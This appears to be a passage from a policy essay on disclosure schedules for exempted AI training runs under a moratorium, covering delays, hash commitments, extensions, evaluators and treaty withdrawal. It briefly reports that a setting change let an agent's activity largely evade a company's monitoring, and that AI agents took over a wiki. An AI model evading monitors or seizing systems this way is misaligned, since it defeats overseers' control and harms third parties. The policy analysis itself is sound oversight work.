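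At about the same time, the World Health Organization (WHO) was drawing up a standard list of 20 items for trial registers. The industry wanted to delay or withhold five of them for some trials: the scientific title, the treatment, the target number of patients, and the main and secondary outcomes to be measured. Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, examined the other 15. Most were administrative, and only five, including the short title and the disease, described the trial. She concluded that outsiders could not make sense of a trial from those five alone.

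An exemption notice containing only "Company A, safety research" would have the same weakness. A notice should include enough detail for a rival or an expert to recognise a suspicious case. That probably means the holder, the specific carve-out, a sentence on the purpose, the run's approximate size and expected dates, and the full record's publication date.

Of the details in a notice, developers may object most to the size of the run. One company told Wan and colleagues that exact FLOP figures, combined with the number of parameters, could give competitors an idea of its approach. A notice could instead give a range, such as 2e24 to 4e24 FLOP. The range should be narrow, since a range of 1e24 to 1e25 would include both a permitted run of 2e24 and an illegal overrun to 8e24.

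Information about security risks can also be split, with general facts published before sensitive details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that specific vulnerabilities need careful disclosure, with advance notice to those who can fix them. But it argues that general information about a model's risks can be public without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. The notice for an exempted run could therefore say that inspectors were testing the model for hacking ability without describing their findings.

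### What the model leaves out

In the example with a notice, never publishing the full record would result in 65 points of harm, four fewer than publishing it at 18 months. By then, scrutiny can prevent almost none of the harm from that run, so the model includes only the small damage that publication still does.

The model leaves out the two main reasons to publish old records, which are deterrence and learning. The formula treats p as fixed, but a promise to publish should lower it. Old records can also show which kinds of application turned out to be false and which inspections caught them, and a regulator can then change its rules. Neither benefit depends on stopping the run that the record describes.

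Even a small allowance for the benefits of deterrence and learning changes the answer. Suppose these benefits are worth 20 points if the record appears immediately, and their value falls at a rate of 0.1 a year. At 18 months they are still worth about 17 points, so publication has a net loss of 52 points, compared with 65 for permanent secrecy. Permanent secrecy would be better only if the benefits were initially worth less than about five points.

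The model also assumes that nobody reacts to the deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economic study of a related problem, more realistically models a public body that sets the deadline and a software vendor that considers it when deciding how quickly and how well to fix a flaw. An equivalent model for exemptions would let developers decide whether to apply, what to write down and whether to cheat, but it would need even more inputs that nobody knows.

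### Schedules for three kinds of exemption

Commercial, safety-research and defence exemptions would differ in how much harm publication does and in what scrutiny can achieve. The following inputs are also invented. They are for a case in which the regulator publishes a notice immediately and permanently withholds any method that would help people evade the ban.

| Input | Commercial | Safety research | Defence |
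|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the notice | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| S for the rest of the record | 95 | 30 | 200 |
| h | 4 months | 6 months | 40 months |
| pH after the notice | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| r | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Public release of the model | Month 7 | Never | Never |

The total costs, including the notice but not deterrence or learning, are:

| Schedule | Commercial | Safety research | Defence |
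|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 65 | 82 | 80 |
| Details at 3 months | 71 | 36 | 219 |
| Details at 6 months | 56 | 40 | 218 |
| Details at 12 months | 47 | 50 | 212 |
| Details at 18 months | 48 | 57 | 205 |
| Details at release | 53 | 82 | 80 |

For the commercial run, delays of 12 and 18 months produce almost the same loss, so the regulator could choose 12 to give outsiders more time before the company's next application. Publishing at release looks slightly worse, but the smooth half-life probably overstates its loss because customers can study a model once it is on sale. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to issue public transparency reports for their models from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the launch halved the secret's remaining value, publishing at release would have the lowest loss, at 39 points compared with 41 for a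 12-month delay.

Tying disclosure to release is a familiar idea in medicine. *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, a survey of people who run clinical trials, found that 31 per cent supported delaying disclosure of the sensitive items and 53 per cent opposed it. Most of the supporters wanted the delay to end when the trial finished or regulators approved the product. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) describes a similar rule for trial results that the drug industry proposed in 2005, with a deadline one year after a drug was first approved and on sale in any country. Under such a deadline, the results for a drug that never reached the market might never appear. An AI developer could likewise avoid disclosure by keeping an exempted model for internal use, so a delay tied to release would also need a final date.

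Safety research gives the opposite result. The secret is worth less, and the notice achieves less because a false safety label is hard to recognise without technical details. Publishing everything immediately gives the lowest loss, 32 points, and each month of delay increases it. Three months might be a reasonable compromise if researchers need time to write up their results, since *Opinions on registering trial details* notes that competition matters increasingly in academic research too.

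The first record of a safety run also could not show how the company later used the model. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose four categories of information about internal models: usage, capabilities, safety measures and governance. The regulator could publish the application and technical plan early, then add a report on how the company used the model.

A defence exemption is the hardest case. The MIRI draft does not list military models among its exemptions, so a military model would have to qualify as another activity "deemed safe" by the Director-General. With a 40-month half-life, b is greater than a, and each of the four fixed delays leads to more than twice as much total expected harm as a notice alone. Publishing the details immediately would be less harmful overall than permanent secrecy only if scrutiny could prevent more than 200 points of expected harm.

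Permanent secrecy would still be a poor rule, because the government would both benefit from the exemption and help decide what to hide. Publishing the details after 15 years would be only nine points worse than never publishing them, and the benefits for deterrence and the historical record could easily make up for that difference.

During the delay, rival governments could tell each other more about their exempted runs than they tell the public. Scher and colleagues point to the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A similar exchange could reassure each government about the other's runs, though it would not reassure citizens who suspected both governments.

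If even naming the holder of an exemption were too dangerous, a government could publish the number of defence exemptions and the rules for granting them. *Secret Law* (2018), an article in a Georgetown University law journal, gives "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law" as its first principle for reform. A count would show whether a supposedly rare exemption had become routine, though it would not expose favouritism.

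### Whether anyone can measure the inputs

A critic could reject the exercise because nobody knows p, H or r, and the estimates of h come from a race that a moratorium would end. The largest possible harms also appear on both sides: an abusive run might produce a catastrophic model, and a published method might help somebody else build one. Small changes in these two unknown probabilities could reverse the result.

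This is a decisive objection to using the formula to calculate a delay of, say, 13.9 months, but a weaker objection to using it to examine a proposed delay. The best delay depends only on the two half-lives and the ratio of S to pH, so anyone defending a particular length can work out the assumptions behind it. With half-lives of four and 12 months, 18 months is the best delay only if pH is 37.5 per cent of S. A legislator who thinks abuse is a bigger danger than that should want a shorter delay.

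Some conclusions also hold over a wide range of inputs. In the first worked case, any delay from about 10 to 19 months keeps the loss within two points of the minimum. If preventing almost all the harm depends on stopping a run that lasts a month or two, a one-year delay is not useful for prevention at any plausible half-life.

However, the inputs are easy to manipulate. A developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate S, and an official who has just granted an exemption will not want to give a high estimate of p. The law should therefore set the delay for each kind of exemption in advance. It could require a review after the first few years, once published records give some idea of how often abuse occurs and how long details stay valuable.

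### Whether a notice gives away strategy

Developers could reply that the notice itself is the secret, because it reveals which market a company means to enter and roughly when.

Drug companies made the same argument about trial registers. BIO (2005), the American biotechnology trade association, warned that the disputed items could show competitors a company's research targets and expose a whole programme to copying. A GSK executive made a similar complaint about development strategies and marketing timetables, and proposed keeping the sensitive items in a "lockbox" (FDAnews, *GSK official supports lockbox approach to publishing trial data*).

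WHO rejected these arguments after two years of consultation. *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* reports that on 19 May 2006 it decided companies should disclose all 20 items when they register a trial. The project's manager, Ida Sim, and her colleagues wrote that the case for delay was "neither convincing nor compelling". One reason they gave, quoted by Health Care Renewal (2006), was that some companies already disclosed everything and others nothing, which made them doubt that disclosure was so threatening. Humphreys, in *Clinical trials initiative*, quotes a researcher who said that no objector had given a concrete example of full disclosure at registration harming a trial or its sponsor.

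The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that feared disclosure had mostly avoided it, and one that had lost a market to a copycat might not want to explain how. The objectors also worried about patents, because disclosing a drug's name or a trial's outcome early could sometimes prevent a company from getting one. That worry matters less for training methods, which AI developers mostly keep as trade secrets.

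The regulator would also publish notices of competitors' exemptions, so each company would learn about its rivals as well as reveal information to them. The exchange would still be uneven, since a small firm with one idea has more to lose than a large firm with many, and a foreign government outside the agreement would publish nothing in return.

In the model's example where a notice cuts pH from 200 to 60, publishing the notice could lose the developer up to about 37 of the record's 100 points before publishing everything immediately became the better option. A developer objecting to the notice would therefore have to show that its name and the run's purpose and approximate size were worth more than a third of the entire record. Even then, the regulator could publish the general ground for the exemption.

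## Rules that make a delay hold

A twelve-month delay means little if the exemption holder can choose when it begins or if officials can extend it in private. The rules below are mostly inferences from similar systems, because no regulator has applied them to training runs.

### The starting event

Suppose a company applies for an exemption on 1 January 2030 and receives it on 1 February. It trains its model from 1 March to 1 June and launches it on 1 October. With a twelve-month delay, each possible starting event gives a different publication date and a different way to postpone it:

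| Starting event | Publication date | How someone could postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 1 January 2031 | The company withdraws its application and files a new one |
| Grant | 1 February 2031 | The regulator replaces the exemption with an amended one |
| First computation | 1 March 2031 | The company describes its early training as a test |
| End of the run | 1 June 2031 | The company keeps training slowly |
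| Release of the model | 1 October 2031 | The company uses the model only internally |

The end of the run is especially easy to postpone. If the exemption allows 2e24 FLOP, the company could use 98 per cent of it by 1 June 2030 and run the rest on a single H100. At half its peak speed, that chip would need about two and a half years for the remaining 4e22 FLOP. The run would officially end in December 2032, and the record would become public in December 2033 instead of June 2031.

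The company could also split the run in two. It might finish a general medical model on 1 June 2030, then get another exemption to train the same model on laboratory methods for handling viruses, finishing on 1 March 2031. If the delay started at the end of each run, the record published in June 2031 would describe an ordinary medical model, and the public would not learn what the company had wanted it for until March 2032. Under the thresholds in the MIRI draft, further training of up to 1e23 FLOP might not need an exemption, so its record might never appear.

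The European Union has faced similar problems with its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* explains that the summary is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. A developer that trains the model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company that modifies another company's model needs to describe only the data it added.

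Models already on sale when the duty began in August 2025 had two more years to comply. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future warned that developers might therefore present new models as incremental updates of old ones. Developers would face the same temptation under any rule that started a new delay for each new version of a model.

The delay should probably start on the date the exemption is granted, because the holder cannot change that date. An amended exemption would have to keep its original date, and any further training of the same weights would have to count as part of the original run. The holder could disclose work done after publication in a supplement every six months. An unused exemption could lapse after 90 days, because a company that waited eleven months before training would otherwise have almost nothing to disclose on the due date. For refused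 applications, the delay could start on the day of the refusal.

A legislator might still prefer to count the delay from the end of the run, since the most informative results exist only then. The law would then need a final deadline that no later event can change. For example, the record could be due six months after the run ends or 18 months after the grant, whichever comes first. The company above would publish on 1 December 2030. If it used the single-chip trick, it would gain eight months, until 1 August 2031, instead of two and a half years. A company that honestly took nine months to finish its run would still get the full six months of confidentiality.

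### Extensions

Some holders will have a good reason for more time, such as an unfixed security flaw. A holder could apply for an extension at least 90 days before the publication date, and the regulator would publish on time if nobody had decided by then. Some hedge funds have gained time by filing hopeless requests, and this rule would prevent that.

The officials who granted the exemption should not decide on extensions, because late publication protects them as well as the holder. A panel from outside the regulator could decide instead. To get an extension, the holder would have to identify the passage it wants to withhold, describe the harm that publishing it would cause, and explain what had changed since the exemption was granted. A general complaint about competitors should fail, because the legislature would already have considered competition when it set the length of the delay.

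An extension should apply only to the passage in question and end when the reason for it ends. American tax rulings work partly this way, because the IRS must publish soon after the taxpayer's transaction is complete.

Extensions also need a cap. Suppose the panel can extend secrecy by six months at a time, holders always ask, and the panel agrees in 95 per cent of cases. Half of the records would still be secret after almost seven years. With a cap of two extensions, none could stay secret for more than one extra year. The Kennedy records had a deadline but no cap on extensions, and presidents postponed their release five times.

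A passage might still be dangerous when its last extension runs out. If it describes a way to evade the ban, it belongs among the methods the regulator withholds indefinitely. Holders would then try to get ordinary secrets into that category. The panel could resist this by requiring a technical explanation of how each method would help an evader, and by publishing how much material it had put in the category.

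Every quarter, the panel could also publish how many extensions holders requested, how many it granted and on what grounds. These totals would reveal nothing about any model, but if the panel had approved 40 of 42 requests, legislators would know to ask why.

### Early release

Four kinds of event could bring publication forward: a serious incident, a violation, a leak and the launch of the model.

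If an exempted model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would need to know quickly what the model could do. Within two weeks of such an incident, the regulator could publish the run's purpose, the test results and a description of the safeguards, leaving out any weakness the developer had not yet fixed. The law should define a serious incident by facts such as unauthorised access or the theft of weights, because exemption holders would rarely trigger their own disclosure if they alone decided what counted. OpenAI, for example, decided that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was not a security incident.

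After a violation, the finding and the evidence should be published once the holder has had perhaps 30 days to reply. Investigators may need to delay publication longer if they have other suspects, but a court could limit that delay. The online MIRI text already relaxes confidentiality after a violation, but only towards member states and only if the agency finds the violation. Letting a court or an inspector from either government make the finding would reduce this dependence on the agency.

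After a leak, the regulator gains little by keeping the leaked pages secret, and confirming which pages are genuine would stop forgeries from spreading. The regulator should not publish the rest of the record, however, because a competitor could then obtain all of it by leaking one page.

A launch makes much of the commercial information public anyway, so the regulator could release the run's purpose, compute figures and ordinary test results the same day. A company might try to avoid this by selling only to selected customers or only abroad. The law could count any use by an outside customer, in any country, as a launch.

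### Release by default or by decision

Under release by default, the regulator publishes the record on the due date unless the panel has ordered otherwise. If release requires a decision, the record stays closed until an official approves it. When an overworked reviewer misses the date, the regulator publishes unchecked pages under the first rule, while even harmless pages stay secret under the second.

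The risk of releasing a dangerous method by mistake justifies reviewing a few passages before release, but not requiring approval for the whole record. During the run, inspectors could mark passages that might describe evasion methods. Those passages would stay closed until the panel decided whether to release them, and the regulator would publish the rest by default.

A default also needs protection against officials who do not publish. The regulator could encrypt the record and split the key among five independent bodies so that any three could open it. No single office could then block publication, but three bodies could collude to open the record early.

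### Hash commitments

During the delay, an official or a company might alter an embarrassing record. If the regulator approved a run of 2e24 FLOP and its inspectors measured 8e24, somebody could change the measurement to 2e24 before the public saw it, but a hash commitment would reveal the change.

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a document of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. It turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that begins with d7a8fbb3. If the sentence ends with a full stop, the code begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 code, or to work backwards from a code to an unknown document.

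For the record of the overrun, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The inspectors write "Run 17 used 8.0e24 FLOP" in a file and add a long random value.
2. They calculate the code for the whole file, including the random value.
3. The regulator publishes the code on the same day and sends copies to other governments, so that it cannot quietly replace the code later.
4. The regulator keeps the file and the random value confidential.
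5. On the publication date it releases both, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the codes.

If somebody had changed 8.0e24 to 2.0e24, the codes would not match.

The random value prevents rivals from guessing the contents. Without it, a rival who knew the standard wording could calculate a code for every likely figure. There are only 91 possibilities between 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP in steps of 1e23, and a laptop could try them all in less than a second. A 256-bit random value multiplies the number of possibilities by about 1e77, which makes trying them all infeasible.

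If one code covered the whole record and the regulator had to remove a passage, the redacted file would no longer match the code. The regulator could instead give each section its own random value and code. Readers could then check the published sections, and the remaining codes would show that others existed. Monitoring results arrive throughout a run, so inspectors could publish a new code every week and include the previous code in each new file. That way, nobody could later insert or delete a week's file without breaking the sequence.

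The appendix to the MIRI draft forbids inspectors from taking storage devices out of a training facility. Inspectors could still write down a 64-character hash of a record, which would let them detect later changes to it without taking any of its contents out of the facility.

A hash commitment proves that a document has not changed, but it doesn't prove that the document was true. If the company gave inspectors false figures on the first day, the hashes would still match. A hash also can't restore a destroyed file or show anything about facts the inspectors never wrote down. A regulator could even prepare two versions, publish hashes for both and later reveal the more flattering one, so each run should have only one official sequence of hashes.

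### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need the evidence behind a record to check whether it was true. The most useful evidence is the training logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during the run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could repeat part of a training run and compare the result with what the developer declared. For example, they could start from the week-six checkpoint, use the declared code and data, and check whether the result is close to the week-seven checkpoint. This would test the developer's account as well as the integrity of the file. However, researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test.

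The holder should have to keep the logs, code, data and a set of checkpoints for some time after publication, because outsiders cannot question a record until they have read it. Three years would match the time limit for challenging a suspicious tax ruling. Storage would be cheap. A few large disks would hold 20 checkpoints of one terabyte each, although files that allow training to resume exactly can be several times larger.

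The greater drawback of storing checkpoints is that they could be stolen. The regulator could require the holder to keep them offline under two locks, with inspectors holding one of the keys. It might let the holder delete most of them earlier if inspectors had already rerun a random sample of the training steps. Destroying evidence before the permitted date should be a violation in itself. Otherwise, a holder with something to hide would accept a small fine for careless record-keeping.

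### Who can act before the public

Inspectors and other treaty parties can see the record during the delay. Inspectors can stop a run on the day they discover an abuse, if the law gives them that power, and other parties can confront the government that allowed it. But either may prefer to stay quiet, especially if two governments have each granted a doubtful exemption.

Legislators can hold closed hearings and cut budgets, but confidentiality limits what they can do with the information. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter about a secret surveillance programme, objecting that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The letter became public in December 2005, after a newspaper had revealed the programme. A legislative committee that reviews exemptions would need its own technical staff and the right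 to publish its conclusion, even if the evidence must stay secret.

Whistleblowers may know about an abuse before any inspector does. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but note that their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a mislabelled training run, which many engineers would know about, than a private favour between two officials. If each person who knew had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting the abuse within a year, the chance of at least one report in that year would be about 64 per cent with 50 engineers and about 4 per cent with two officials.

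The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has recently opened two such channels, a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access alone is not enough, because companies still choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these choices as decisions. An exemption record should therefore include who decided to stop testing and why.

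### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest kind of confidential reviewer is the embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the first trial, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, allowing that activity to largely escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, sooner than any published record could have led to a correction.

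The paper sets out four levels of public disclosure for such reviews: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. It recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. Before publication, the developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

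Open-ended correction periods and broad redaction rights could weaken a disclosure rule for exempted runs. A correction period with no end date could postpone publication indefinitely, so the report should appear on a fixed day with any remaining disagreement attached. A right to redact "commercially sensitive" information might cover almost everything about a training method. When METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. METR's wider report on frontier risks omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

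The paper calls for guarantees that developers cannot block publication of evaluators' findings. A clause that let them do so might persuade a reluctant company to admit evaluators voluntarily, but a company with an exemption has asked for a privilege, so the regulator does not need to offer it that clause.

### Whether reviewers could replace publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the best case for relying on confidential reviewers. The company says it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them share their evidence and conclusions. An expert who can question engineers and run tests will usually learn more than a member of the public who reads a file a year later,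 and can warn of problems in time to act on them.

The terms of that access show why this is not enough. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but may not see the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question its redactions. But evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Reuters earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

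OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A company that offers access voluntarily can narrow it like this without breaking any law.

Reviewers may also come to favour the company they review, a problem known as capture. Both companies choose their own evaluators, who may hope for more work or a job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and making them wait before joining a company they assessed or a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Rotation is difficult because new evaluators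 have to learn each company's systems, and few people have the necessary skills.

A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on exemption holders. But the evaluators would then depend on the regulator, and because they study the company, they would still be unlikely to notice favouritism among the regulator's officials. Their review is a good reason to accept a delay in publishing technical details, but a much weaker reason to keep the exemption decision itself secret. Later publication would let outsiders check for anything the evaluators had missed.

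### What happened to the EU training summaries

The EU has required developers to publish training-data summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce this duty until a year later. During that year, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that large developers were delaying and waiting for a competitor to publish first.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have counted the results:

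| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A handful, from four providers | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

By March, the four providers had all published summaries for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from any leading developer, even though small research teams had written good ones.

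Enforcement led more companies to publish summaries. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined its informal talks. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. By December, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published at least one summary each. So had the Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, though in August the researchers had found only one Chinese provider with a summary.

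Compliance is still incomplete. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models without a summary, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The share of models with a summary barely changed between August (66 per cent) and December (63 per cent). This comparison is rough because one summary can cover several models, the list of models without one is preliminary, and the researchers had said they would count some variants separately in future.

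Many summaries also contain little useful information. Of the 64 that the lab had graded by December, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, without specifying the version, and that none named the websites it had crawled. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers discovered them by accident.

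The lab reads the law more strictly than some companies do, and a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke it. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not audit the content of each summary, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 transparency index, but it has four models on the missing list, and the lab found no summary from the company. IBM may have disclosed similar information elsewhere, but readers cannot easily compare documents when each company uses its own format.

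An exemption regulator could avoid much of this trouble by publishing the records itself. It would already hold them, so it would not have to wait for each company to act. A single public register would make the records easy to find, and a standard form would make omissions visible. For older models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* requires developers to state and justify any gaps in their summaries. The same rule could apply to every blank field in an exemption record.

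The company would still have to give the regulator complete information. The best time to insist on this is before the run, when the regulator can refuse to let training start if the form is incomplete. Afterwards, it would have to rely on fines and on refusing the next exemption.

### Withdrawal and the end of the moratorium

A state might leave the treaty, or the moratorium might end, while some records were still confidential. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws. He bases the length of the notice on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far, because the remaining members would need time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

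The four-month notice period for withdrawal is shorter than most of the disclosure delays considered here. Suppose a government exempts a company on 1 February 2030, with publication due a year later. If the government announces its withdrawal on 1 August, it leaves on 1 December, two months before the record is due. Avoiding an embarrassing disclosure could even be one of a government's reasons for withdrawing.

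Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty does not normally cancel obligations that its operation has already created. But a departing government might argue that a duty to publish later was not yet such an obligation. The treaty should therefore state that the duty to publish on the scheduled dates survives withdrawal, and each member should put that duty into its own law.

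Legal duties will not help if the only copy of the record is in a country that has left the treaty. The treaty body could keep encrypted copies in at least two rival countries, with the hash codes already public. The remaining members could then publish the record even if the departing government objected.

The treaty could go further and make the decision, the reasons and the compute figures public on the day of withdrawal, which would remove any benefit from leaving early. The treaty should not bring forward the release of training methods, because a state that leaves to train larger models would be among the first to use them. Harsh exit terms also have a drawback, as Finke expects governments to be less willing to join an agreement that limits their freedom to leave.

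A company could also use the end of the moratorium to avoid disclosure. Finke recommends an agreement that would run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. A company that knew the end date could obtain an exemption with a twelve-month delay eleven months beforehand, and expect the regulator to have closed by the time the record was due. The law should name a successor in advance, such as a national archive, and give it the files, the decryption keys and enough money to publish the records.
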